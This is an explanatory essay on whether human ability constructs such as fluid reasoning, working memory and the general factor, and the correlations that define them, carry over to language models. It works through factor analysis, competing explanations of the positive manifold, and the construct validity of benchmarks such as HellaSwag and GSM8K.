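# Whether human ability constructs and their correlations carry over to language models

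## What ability constructs are and how correlations define them

Psychologists use names such as fluid reasoning, working memory and theory of mind for human abilities that they cannot observe directly. They infer these abilities from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Machine-learning researchers now use the same names to describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether the names mean the same thing for models depends partly on whether models' scores correlate in the same way as people's scores.

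Two tests from the Understanding America Study, an online survey panel of US adults, show how psychologists infer abilities from test scores. *An online population-representative longitudinal cognitive dataset from the Understanding America Study* (Gatz, Darling and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In the number series test, a person works out the missing number in a short series. In the picture vocabulary test, a person types the name of what each picture shows. Skill at one task seems to give little direct help with the other. Yet people who do well on number series also tend to do well on vocabulary, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports the same pattern for cognitive tests in general, however different the skills appear to be. Psychologists infer from this pattern that there is an ability to reason behind the first score, a store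 of knowledge behind the second, and something that the two have in common.

### Scores, correlations and the positive manifold

Each of those inferred abilities is a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that psychologists take test performance to reflect. A test score is usually a count of the items a person got right, and the construct is a hypothesis about why they got that score.

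The evidence for such hypotheses is mostly correlational. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group of test-takers. At 1, the scores rise together in a perfect straight-line relation. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. A correlation describes a group, so it can't be calculated from one person's two scores, and the same two tests may correlate differently in another group.

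Charles Spearman found in 1904 that scores on different mental tests all correlated positively across people, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and, as Deary and colleagues recount, found the pattern in every one, including studies by researchers who had claimed to find no general ability. *If you are good at one intelligence task* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) reports correlations for all 1,891 pairs of 62 tests. Of these correlations, 98% were positive, and the average across all pairs was 0.41. The 44 negative correlations averaged only −0.07, and chance may account for many of them because each participant took only a few of the tests. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* covers 217 adults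 in Ecuador who took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations were positive.

Human ability tests tend to correlate positively, but there are exceptions. *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, reports that an archive of correlation matrices from hundreds of IQ tests often shows some low, zero or negative values. A single negative correlation among models would therefore not set them apart from people. The typical size of the correlations is more informative. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the human average at about 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of tests.

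### From correlations to a factor

Factor analysis is a statistical method that tries to explain a table of correlations with a few unobserved variables, or factors. The simplest version has one factor, F, on which people differ. Each person's score on a test is then a mixture of F and a remainder, which contains whatever skill is peculiar to that test plus measurement error. With every variable on a common scale (mean 0, variance 1), the model for test *i* is:

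score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × F + remainder*ᵢ*

λᵢ is the test's factor loading, which measures how strongly its score depends on the factor F. If the remainders are uncorrelated with F and with one another, any two tests correlate only because both depend on F, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose that number series has a loading of 0.8, vocabulary 0.7 and a memory test 0.6 (invented figures, though not unrealistic ones). The model then predicts three correlations:

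- number series with vocabulary: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- number series with memory: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- vocabulary with memory: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice, psychologists start with the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. For number series, they multiply its correlations with vocabulary and memory, then divide by the correlation between vocabulary and memory. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, the square of its loading, 0.8. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so checking whether one factor is enough takes a fourth test. If that test has a loading of 0.5, a single factor predicts correlations of 0.40 with number series, 0.35 with vocabulary and 0.30 with memory. Suppose the fourth test is reading comprehension and its correlation with vocabulary is 0.60 instead. One factor cannot explain that, so the analyst would add a second, narrower factor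 for verbal tests.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread of its scores across people) that the factor explains. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. The three correlations average 0.49, which is close to the average share of variance because the loadings are roughly equal.

The general factor, or *g*, is the factor shared by all the tests in a large and varied battery. It usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test performance according to Ilić and Gignac, and about 40% according to Deary and colleagues. The range is wider for individual tests, at 30 to 70% according to Kyllonen's review for the OECD, *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*. The general factor does not depend much on the choice of tests, since people rank in much the same order on two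 different varied batteries.

*Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor extracted from test scores, from theoretical *g*, whatever mechanism in the brain might produce that factor. Nobody has identified such a mechanism, and psychologists disagree about whether a single one exists. From here on, *g* means psychometric *g*.

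Many studies report a principal component in place of a factor. A factor is a hypothetical variable that accounts only for the variance the tests share, leaving out what is specific to each test. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, weighted to capture as much of their total variance as possible, including variance specific to individual tests.

The first principal component therefore looks larger than the factor, accounting for about 66% of the variance in the three invented tests, against 50% for the factor. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* found a similar gap in real data, where the same four tests yielded a first component with 55% of the variance and a general factor with 40%. The gap shrinks as a battery grows, so comparing a figure for models with one for people requires knowing which of the two each study computed,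 and from how many tests.

The name a researcher gives a factor is a further guess about what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who finds one large factor behind tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities, and concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains in mime, also loads strongly on the factor. This result leaves the earlier correlations intact but casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.

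### The levels of the CHC hierarchy

The most widely used classification of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels because some tests, such as those of vocabulary and reading comprehension above, correlate more strongly with one another than a general factor alone can explain.

- At the bottom are narrow abilities, such as inducing a rule from examples or knowing the meanings of words. Kyllonen counts about 80.
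- In the middle are broad abilities, each of which covers several narrow ones. Older versions have eight to ten; the version in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a recent meta-analysis, has 17.
- At the top is the general factor.

Fluid reasoning (Gf) is the broad ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, with little help from learned knowledge. Standard tests of it include number series and matrix puzzles, in which a person infers the rule behind a grid of shapes. Crystallised knowledge (Gc), another broad ability, is what a person has picked up from schooling and culture, and vocabulary tests are the classic measure. Working memory (Gwm) means holding information in mind for a short time while using or changing it, for instance when repeating a string of digits backwards. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* explains that Carroll's hierarchy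 listed working memory capacity as a narrow ability, while current versions treat it as a broad one.

These abilities are not sharply distinct even in people. Kyllonen notes that working memory correlates highly with fluid reasoning, as do fluid tests with crystallised tests, and that fluid reasoning is nearly identical to the general factor.

CHC theory is also less unified than its name suggests. The test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999, largely for practical reasons, and McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, reports that neither was happy with the agreement it implied. Horn thought the general factor was a statistical abstraction that didn't correspond to any ability. Carroll defended it as possibly biological, though he acknowledged in print that it might be a mathematical artefact. Critics also say that the theory includes too many abilities on too little evidence,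 and that its supporters tested it mainly on commercial batteries designed around it. McGrew agrees that the second criticism had merit in the early years but considers it moot now. He cites a later analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 test-takers, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is decent evidence for the classification of broad abilities, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the general factor.

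Theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others in order to predict what they will do, comes from a different branch of research. David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term for chimpanzees' ability to infer human goals, and psychologists then studied it in humans. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* (Navarro, Goring and Conway, 2021) recounts that much of this early work examined the age at which children acquire it. Researchers only later turned to differences between adults, which are necessary for calculating correlations. *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities* (Dowker, Frye and Tsuji, 2023) describes a continuing debate over how to define theory of mind and whether it is a single construct.

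Theory of mind has no settled place in CHC theory. The closest ability listed in *Intelligence across humans and machines* is "knowledge of behavioral content", a narrow ability under domain-specific knowledge. Some researchers want to add emotional intelligence as a new broad ability, which would partly overlap with theory of mind. The two also share a test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which asks people to choose the word for the emotion in a photograph of someone's eyes. Navarro and colleagues use it to measure theory of mind, while Kyllonen lists it under emotional intelligence.

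### Why the relations matter for language models

Cronbach and Meehl hold that a construct gets its meaning from the laws, often only statistical, that are expected to connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They call the whole set of these laws a nomological network. On this view, we explain what fluid reasoning is by stating the laws in which it occurs, for example that it correlates with working memory and that it declines from young or middle adulthood while vocabulary holds steady. A test can be said to measure a construct when its scores behave as the network predicts, and predicted absences of correlation count as much as predicted correlations. In their example, a supposed test of anxiety correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The second result helps to rule out the possibility that the test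 measures academic ambition. When a prediction fails, either test or the theory may be wrong, and a single correlation cannot show which.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Small models have a few hundred million parameters and larger ones many billions. Developers train a model by having it repeatedly predict text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. To find out what a model can do, researchers run it on benchmarks, which are collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are very similar in form to psychological tests. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives an item that could come from a human number series test: continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 is correct, any other is an error, and the model's score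 is the average over all items.

Freiesleben argues that when someone calls a model "good at reasoning" because of a benchmark score, people understand the phrase as they would for a human colleague. They expect competence with mathematics or a complicated legal case, and probably broad knowledge and a strong memory as well. For a human colleague, this expectation has a basis in correlations across people, which also determine its strength. If two tests correlate 0.45 across people, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the first will score, on average, 0.45 standard deviations above average on the second. That correlation describes people, so the same inference about a model needs a correlation across models, which human data cannot supply.

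Freiesleben would still begin with CHC theory when testing models, partly because it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what users take the word to mean. He also accepts that the network may be different for models. If number series and vocabulary scores were unrelated across models, a high score on the first would not predict a high score on the second. A user who relied on the human pattern would then be wrong about the model and could not detect the error from the benchmark score alone.

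## Why abilities correlate in people, and which of those causes models share

Psychologists disagree about what causes the positive manifold in people. Their four main explanations each involve a different cause, and language models could share some of these causes but not others. Whether to expect the same pattern in models therefore depends partly on what produces it in people.

A factor can explain why abilities correlate only if test-takers differ in it. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, give the example of a matrix puzzle with shapes in three colours. Solving it requires colour vision, but colour vision doesn't explain differences in scores among people with normal sight, because they all have it. In a group whose colour vision was impaired to varying degrees, it could explain a large part of the differences. Similarly, most models use the transformer architecture,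 a particular layout for a network's calculations, and this shared architecture cannot by itself make some of them better than others.

### A common cause

The oldest explanation is that one property of a person raises or lowers all their scores together. It goes back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman, 1904). Spearman thought of this property as a kind of mental energy. On this account, the F in the one-factor model is a real cause as well as a statistical summary.

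Spearman tested for a single common factor by comparing ratios of correlations. If one factor produces all the correlations, any two tests' correlations with each of the remaining tests are in the same ratio. In the earlier invented example, number series and vocabulary would correlate 0.48 and 0.42 with the memory test, and 0.40 and 0.35 with the fourth test. Both pairs are in the ratio 8 to 7, which is the ratio of the two tests' loadings. Spearman found roughly constant ratios in real data and took them as proof of a general factor.

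Later researchers looked for the cause in the brain. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency among the candidates. The known effects are modest. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence in adults at about 0.4, or 16% of the variance. Kovacs and Conway consider the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor. They also report that very simple laboratory tasks each correlate with IQ below 0.30 and do not correlate with one another, which suggests several separate sources.

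A brain injury can impair spatial skills and leave verbal skills intact, or the reverse, which is evidence against a single ability that people use on every test. This evidence doesn't rule out a common property, such as neural speed, that could affect many separate abilities. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, held a view of this kind and denied that *g* was a mental process.

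Inherited differences, illness and schooling could also act as common causes if they affect many abilities at once. But environmental influences may well affect some tests much more than others. Average scores have risen over the generations, a trend called the Flynn effect. According to Kovacs and Conway, the gains reached 15 IQ points per generation on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

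Size is an obvious candidate for a common cause in models. Developers choose a model's number of parameters and its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it. Both can differ between models by factors of hundreds, and increasing them tends to improve scores on many tests at once.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points to two further possible causes. Later models are better at nearly everything, and developers optimise their models for well-known benchmarks. A developer who prepared a model for five benchmarks could raise all five scores without giving it any general ability. Release date seems to explain only part of the correlation. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance, and it still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the linear trend with release date.

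Several proposed causes of the correlations in people, such as genes and illness, have no counterpart in models. Processing speed also matters less. A slower computer delays a network's answers but doesn't change them, so speed can't explain why one model gets more items right than another unless the test has a time limit.

### Sampling from many small elements

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that Spearman's evidence did not prove his conclusion. In Thomson's experiment, the total on a set of dice represents a boy's score on a test. Two tests can have some dice in common, in which case Thomson left those dice lying and threw the rest again for the second test. The expected correlation between the two totals is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two tests' numbers of dice. One of his tests used 20 dice and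 another 21, with five in common:

5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24

Thomson set up ten tests using 145 dice. 109 dice counted towards one test only and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so there was no general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy, and applied Spearman's criterion, which should be close to 1 when a general factor is present. It averaged 1.04; a correction for sampling error can push it slightly above 1. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to begin to distinguish his table of correlations from one with a real general factor.

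Thomson chose the overlaps to produce this result, so the experiment is little evidence of how likely such overlaps are in a mind. It does show that Spearman's calculations could not detect whether a general ability was present. Thomson added that the existence of general ability remained "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics went.

In later books, Thomson replaced the arranged overlaps with random ones. Suppose that the mind contains *N* small elements, which he called bonds, and that these vary independently and equally across people. One test draws on a random share *p*₁ of the elements, and another on a random share *p*₂. The expected correlation follows from the rule for dice:

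- The tests use *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N* elements.
- On average, they have *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements in common.
- Their expected correlation is *p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*), which simplifies to √(*p*₁*p*₂).

If two tests draw on shares of 0.6 and 0.5 of the elements, their expected correlation is √0.30, or about 0.55. In a pool of 100 elements, they would use 60 and 50 and have about 30 in common. A single factor would give the same correlation if the tests' loadings were 0.77 and 0.71, the square roots of the two shares. Random sampling of elements therefore reproduces the one-factor pattern on average, even though no single element affects every test.

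Tredoux objects that an element able to contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. This is a fair objection to the random version, in which the pool as a whole acts as a general factor. It is weaker against the dice experiment, where no die could contribute to more than half of the tests.

There is also evidence against random sampling. Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three problems that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised:

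- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although they should draw on few elements.
- Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tasks correlate highly.
- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific skill, whereas the loss of randomly shared elements should impair many.

The elements could be genes rather than parts of the brain. Kovacs and Conway describe a genetic version of the theory, in which any mental task depends on many neurons and the growth of those neurons depends on many genes. Two tasks will therefore share some genes, and people who carry favourable versions of them will tend to do better at both tasks.

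Sampling depends very little on human biology, as the dice example shows. In a network, the elements could be circuits, which are groups of parameters that carry out one small job, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. If several tests use the same circuits, and models differ in how well they have learned those circuits, scores on the tests should correlate.

They could also be pieces of training text. A page of worked physics problems may help a model with arithmetic, technical vocabulary and reasoning, so models that trained on more such pages would do better on tests of all three. Krakauer lists overlapping training text as one way correlations could arise without a shared mechanism. For this to work, different tests must draw on some of the same text, but models must differ in what they trained on, since identical training text could not explain why some models score higher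 than others.

### Mutualism, or abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out uncorrelated in childhood and become correlated because each helps the others to develop. A better short-term memory, for example, helps a child to find better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where similar equations describe species that affect one another's growth. For ability *i*, the equation is:

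dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the person's present level of ability *i*, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which it is growing.
- aᵢ sets how steeply the ability grows.
- Kᵢ is the level at which growth would stop without help from other abilities. It represents limits such as the size and speed of the neural systems involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability *i* gets from ability *j*, and Σⱼ adds up this help over all the other abilities.

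The part before the plus sign describes growth that is fast at first and levels off as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The part after it adds the growth due to other abilities. In the basic model, a and K differ from person to person, while M is the same for everyone.

Growth stops when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An adult's level of each ability is thus that ability's own limit plus a contribution from all the other abilities. The steepness aᵢ no longer appears in the equation, so in this model children who develop faster do not end up at a higher level.

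Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions. In the first simulation, the abilities had unrelated limits and did not help each other grow, and their correlations were close to zero. The second represented a common cause by making the limits correlate at 0.5, still with no help between abilities. The abilities then also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. In the third, the limits were unrelated again, but each ability helped the others grow, with every M set to 0.05. The correlations were again about 0.5, and a single factor fitted well.

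The last result is easy to check by hand. With these settings, the equation for adult levels gives:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability now contains the same sum. If each limit has a variance of 1 and we leave out the common divisor, each ability has a variance of 2.04 and any two abilities have a covariance of 1.04. Their correlation is 1.04 / 2.04, or 0.51.

The sum of the limits predicts who does well overall, but it is not a single capacity that people have in different amounts. One person may have a high sum because their limits on memory are exceptionally high, and another because their limits on language are. The broad abilities of CHC theory can arise in the same way. Van der Maas and colleagues got four group factors and a general factor by making abilities help each other strongly within four groups and weakly between them. The two causes can also operate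 together, since genes, illness or schooling could make the limits themselves correlate.

The evidence for mutualism in people is mixed. The model fits a classic finding that test performance in the first three years of life hardly predicts performance at 18. But if correlations build up during childhood, the general factor should grow stronger with age. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) compares the factor's strength in 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. The factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase may have come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. The paper treats this as a failure to confirm the theory but notes important limitations. Kovacs and Conway also doubt that learning in one area helps much in unrelated areas, though they find mutualism a plausible explanation of why similar skills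 cluster.

Training resembles childhood in that a language model's abilities grow from almost nothing. The same parameters serve many tasks, so adjusting them to predict one kind of text also changes how the model handles other kinds. These changes could spread gains from one ability to another, or they could interfere with each other, which corresponds to a negative M. The simulated correlations remained when about 5% of the M values were negative, so occasional interference would not rule out this explanation. Training experiments are needed to test whether gains spread in this way.

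### Process overlap and shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping processes but drop the assumption that the overlap is random. In their account, nearly all tests require some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating what one remembers and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Each test also requires processes specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones. Only tests with similar content share these specific processes, so those tests cluster (Burgoyne et al., 2022).

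One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8. The obvious next number is 16, but the answer choices are 9, 12, 14 and 20. The solver has to suppress the doubling rule and look for another, such as a gap that grows by two each time, which gives 14. A matrix puzzle contains no numbers but requires similar suppression, so people who are bad at this will tend to lose marks on both tests.

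The theory differs most from Thomson's in how the processes combine. Dice add up, so a high throw on one makes up for a low throw on another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as the verbal processes, but not between domains. To answer an item correctly, a person has to succeed in every domain that it involves:

P(correct) = P(executive) × P(verbal) × …

For each domain, the probability of success is eˢ / (1 + eˢ), where s is the sum of a(θ − b) over the processes the item uses. Here θ is the person's level on a process, b is the item's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply success depends on that level.

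Because the chances of success on each part of an item multiply, executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose that two people have a 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of managing the verbal part of an item. If both have a 0.9 chance on the executive part, their chances of a correct answer are 0.54 and 0.81. If both have only a 0.3 chance on the executive part, these fall to 0.18 and 0.27. When executive processes are this weak, the difference in verbal skill matters much less, and executive failures cause most errors on most tests. Correlations between tests should therefore be stronger in groups with weaker executive processes, and among tests that make heavier executive demands.

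Kovacs and Conway draw on experiments by John Duncan in which people had to switch between two streams of letters and digits when a cue appeared. Some participants failed to follow this instruction during the task, even though they could recall it afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a fluid reasoning test did this, but few who scored above average did. More complex instructions caused more of these lapses, but a more demanding task did not.

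On this theory, *g* is a result of the correlations and doesn't explain them. Kovacs and Conway compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and occupation without causing them. Several executive processes with overlapping roles are enough to produce the correlations, even if no single process is present in every test. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) take the same position in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, a later account of the theory. They also accept that other causes, including mutualism, may contribute to the correlations.

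Transformers contain a component called attention, which determines how much weight each earlier word gets when the network predicts the next one. The name is not evidence that models have a limited executive system like the human one. A better candidate for a bottleneck would be the ability to keep following instructions throughout a long answer. A model that strays from the question, or gives its answer in a form that the scoring program can't read, will lose marks on every benchmark, whatever its other abilities.

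If this is the cause, correlations should be stronger among weaker models. But a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. When the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores vary too little to correlate strongly with scores on other tests.

### The same correlations from different causes

Psychologists can't tell from a table of correlations alone what caused them. Van der Maas and colleagues got correlations of about 0.5, and a single well-fitting factor, from two quite different causes. In some special cases, including when all abilities help each other equally, the mutualism model and the one-factor model are statistically equivalent. According to Kovacs and Conway, other researchers have shown mathematically that a general factor can't be statistically distinguished from sampling either.

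A positive manifold in models would not show that their scores correlate for the same reason as people's. Human scores might correlate because of executive bottlenecks, for example, and model scores because of training compute, yet the two tables of correlations could look alike. The factor summarising the models' scores would then need its own interpretation, even if it had the same loadings as the human one.

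Models' abilities could still be correlated even though models have no childhood, no genes and, as far as anyone has shown, no executive system like ours. Scores generated with Thomson's dice passed Spearman's test without any of these causes. Anyone who argues that the correlations won't hold in models has to show, with data from models, that nothing else produces them.

Krakauer cites evidence of a general factor in mice, and *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* notes that the pattern also occurs in non-human species. If these findings hold up, neither schooling nor language is necessary for a positive manifold. They don't show that language models would have one, however, because mice, like people, have inherited differences, nervous systems and a period of growth.

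Researchers can't tell the explanations apart from a single set of correlations. They can check whether the correlations weaken among models of similar size, or change a cause directly and see which scores change. The table shows what to expect if each explanation were the main one for models. The causes could also operate together, which would make the results less clear.

| Explanation | What could play its part in models | What it predicts for models |
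|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Parameter count, training compute or preparation for benchmarks | Correlations become much weaker among models that are equal on the cause, such as models with the same training compute |
| Sampling | Circuits that several tests use, or training text that helps with several tests | Tests correlate more strongly when they use more of the same circuits or text; disabling a circuit lowers scores only on the tests that use it |
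| Mutualism | Gains that spread from one ability to another during training | Correlations are weak early in training and grow stronger; training one ability also improves others |
| Process overlap | Following instructions and keeping track of them | Correlations are stronger among weaker models and on tests with complex instructions; simpler instructions weaken them |

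## Stating what would count as carrying over, and choosing the tests

The claim that fluid reasoning "carries over" to language models could mean at least five things, ranging roughly from weak to strong. A different result would refute each one, so some could be true while others are false.

- Scores on different ability tests correlate positively across models. Correlations at or below zero between many pairs of reliable tests would refute this. One or two would not, because human batteries contain a few as well.
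- The tests fall into the same groups. In people, number series goes with other reasoning tests, and vocabulary goes with tests of knowledge. This claim would be false if, across models, number series went with vocabulary and not with the other reasoning tests.
- The construct keeps its pattern of strong and weak relations. Psychologists expect fluid reasoning to be closely related to working memory and much less to emotional intelligence. The claim fails if models' reasoning scores follow both equally closely.
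- The test relates to the construct as it does in people, a property called measurement invariance, for which psychologists have formal checks. A person and a model with equal reasoning ability would then have the same chance of solving any given item. Items that are much easier for models than for equally able people would refute this.
- The same process produces the answers. This is false if people work out the rule behind a number series while models recall the series from their training text.

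The order is only rough, because a shared process doesn't guarantee the human correlations. If every model carried out the process equally well, it would explain none of the differences in their scores, just as colour vision explains none of the differences in scores among people with normal sight.

Finding a low correlation where the human pattern predicts one is better evidence that the pattern carries over than finding another high correlation. If reasoning and working memory scores correlate 0.75 across a set of models, the result fits the human pattern, but it also fits the simpler hypothesis that larger models are better at everything. If reasoning correlates only 0.20 with emotional intelligence in the same models, size alone is a poor explanation, because it should have raised all three scores together. The simpler hypothesis must be taken seriously, since *Quantifying construct validity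 in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that size predicted scores on a public leaderboard so strongly that the main factor from a standard factor analysis seemed to be a stand-in for size.

Freiesleben also uses emotional intelligence as his example of a low correlation, but he predicts that it won't correlate with reasoning at all. That is probably too strict, because the general factor in CHC theory implies some positive correlation between any two abilities, and emotional intelligence may be an ability. It is safer to predict that reasoning correlates more strongly with working memory than with emotional intelligence.

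### Freiesleben's case for writing the network first

Freiesleben argues that developers should write down the nomological network before building tests. Often they instead collect difficult problems, call the collection a reasoning benchmark and interpret the score as reasoning ability. The test then covers whatever the available data happens to cover, and may miss important parts of reasoning.

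Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. This is hard to show for a language model, because researchers who study the inner workings of networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from a score. Freiesleben accepts that this avoids having to show that the construct exists, but objects that it gives little help in working out what reasoning is.

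His own procedure has four steps:

1. State which narrow tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Two independently built benchmarks for one task should correlate strongly, and if people will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should predict how well it does that.
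3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and compare its correlations with the predicted ones.
4. Where they disagree, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben would take the first network from CHC theory and let it diverge from there. Although CHC theory summarises correlations across people, starting from it need not assume that the construct carries over, because its predictions can still fail for language models. The danger of circularity comes at the fourth step, where Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark before the theory, on the grounds that benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable for a single failure, but a researcher who keeps replacing benchmarks until the correlations match CHC theory has made the theory impossible to refute.

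One way to avoid this is to check the quality of the tests without using the disputed relation. If two reasoning tests agree closely, and so do two working memory tests, but neither reasoning test correlates with either memory test, the network of expected relations is more likely to be wrong than the tests are.

The argument that starting from CHC theory keeps "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning is less convincing, because Freiesleben also holds that revising the network revises the meaning of the construct. The meanings therefore stay aligned only while the human network fits. Suppose researchers find that reasoning and working memory are unrelated across models and remove the link from the network. "Reasoning" then has one technical meaning for people and another for models, but users who read a model's reasoning score will still expect the human pattern. Starting from CHC theory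 can reveal this mismatch but doesn't remove it. Giving the model construct a different or qualified name would at least warn users.

### Whether the benchmarks deserve their labels

Researchers can't compare a prediction about fluid reasoning with benchmark scores until they decide which benchmarks measure fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac assigned 12 tests to four CHC abilities on theoretical grounds, and several of these assignments are doubtful.

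They classed HellaSwag as fluid reasoning. Each item describes the start of a scene and offers four continuations. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Choosing this continuation requires inference, which supports the label. But a test of fluid reasoning should need little learned knowledge, and this item depends on knowing about dogs and baths. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, presents it as a test of commonsense inference.

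Even that description may be too generous. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the question text and gave models only the four possible endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, and all ten models got the same 18% of questions right without the question text. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, many of which are nonsense, so a model can often succeed by choosing the best-written option. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong. The question text still matters somewhat, since one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 65% without it in a separate check.

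GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, more plausibly measures fluid reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out a CHC division of fluid reasoning into deductive, inductive and quantitative parts, and GSM8K fits the quantitative part. A good reasoning test should cover all three parts, or at least not depend heavily on one. Ilić and Gignac's other two tests of fluid reasoning are HellaSwag and a set of elementary mathematics questions, so none of the three covers inductive reasoning. They describe their measures of fluid reasoning as acceptable at best, and suggest analogies, letter series and syllogisms as better verbal tests.

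Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what GSM8K requires by disabling parts of a model. For each of ten abilities, they used 2,000 questions to locate the parameters that mattered most to it. They then set about 1% of the parameters in one type of layer to zero and measured the loss on each benchmark:

impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

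If a model's score on a four-option test fell from 75% to 50%, the impact would be 25/50, or 0.5. For GSM8K, the largest impacts came from recalling knowledge and from understanding how the things in a passage are related, while quantitative reasoning had only a moderate impact. This is some evidence against labelling GSM8K purely as a reasoning test, but the main results come from one model with eight billion parameters, and the labels on the 2,000 questions for each ability could also be wrong.

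In Winogrande, which Ilić and Gignac classed as a test of reading and writing, a model fills in the missing word in a short text. In one item, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to make room, and the model has to choose which of the two places is small. To do this, it has to understand the sentence and also know that people move furniture out of places that are too full. The Winograd Schema Challenge, an earlier test with similar items, was meant to measure common sense, according to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018).

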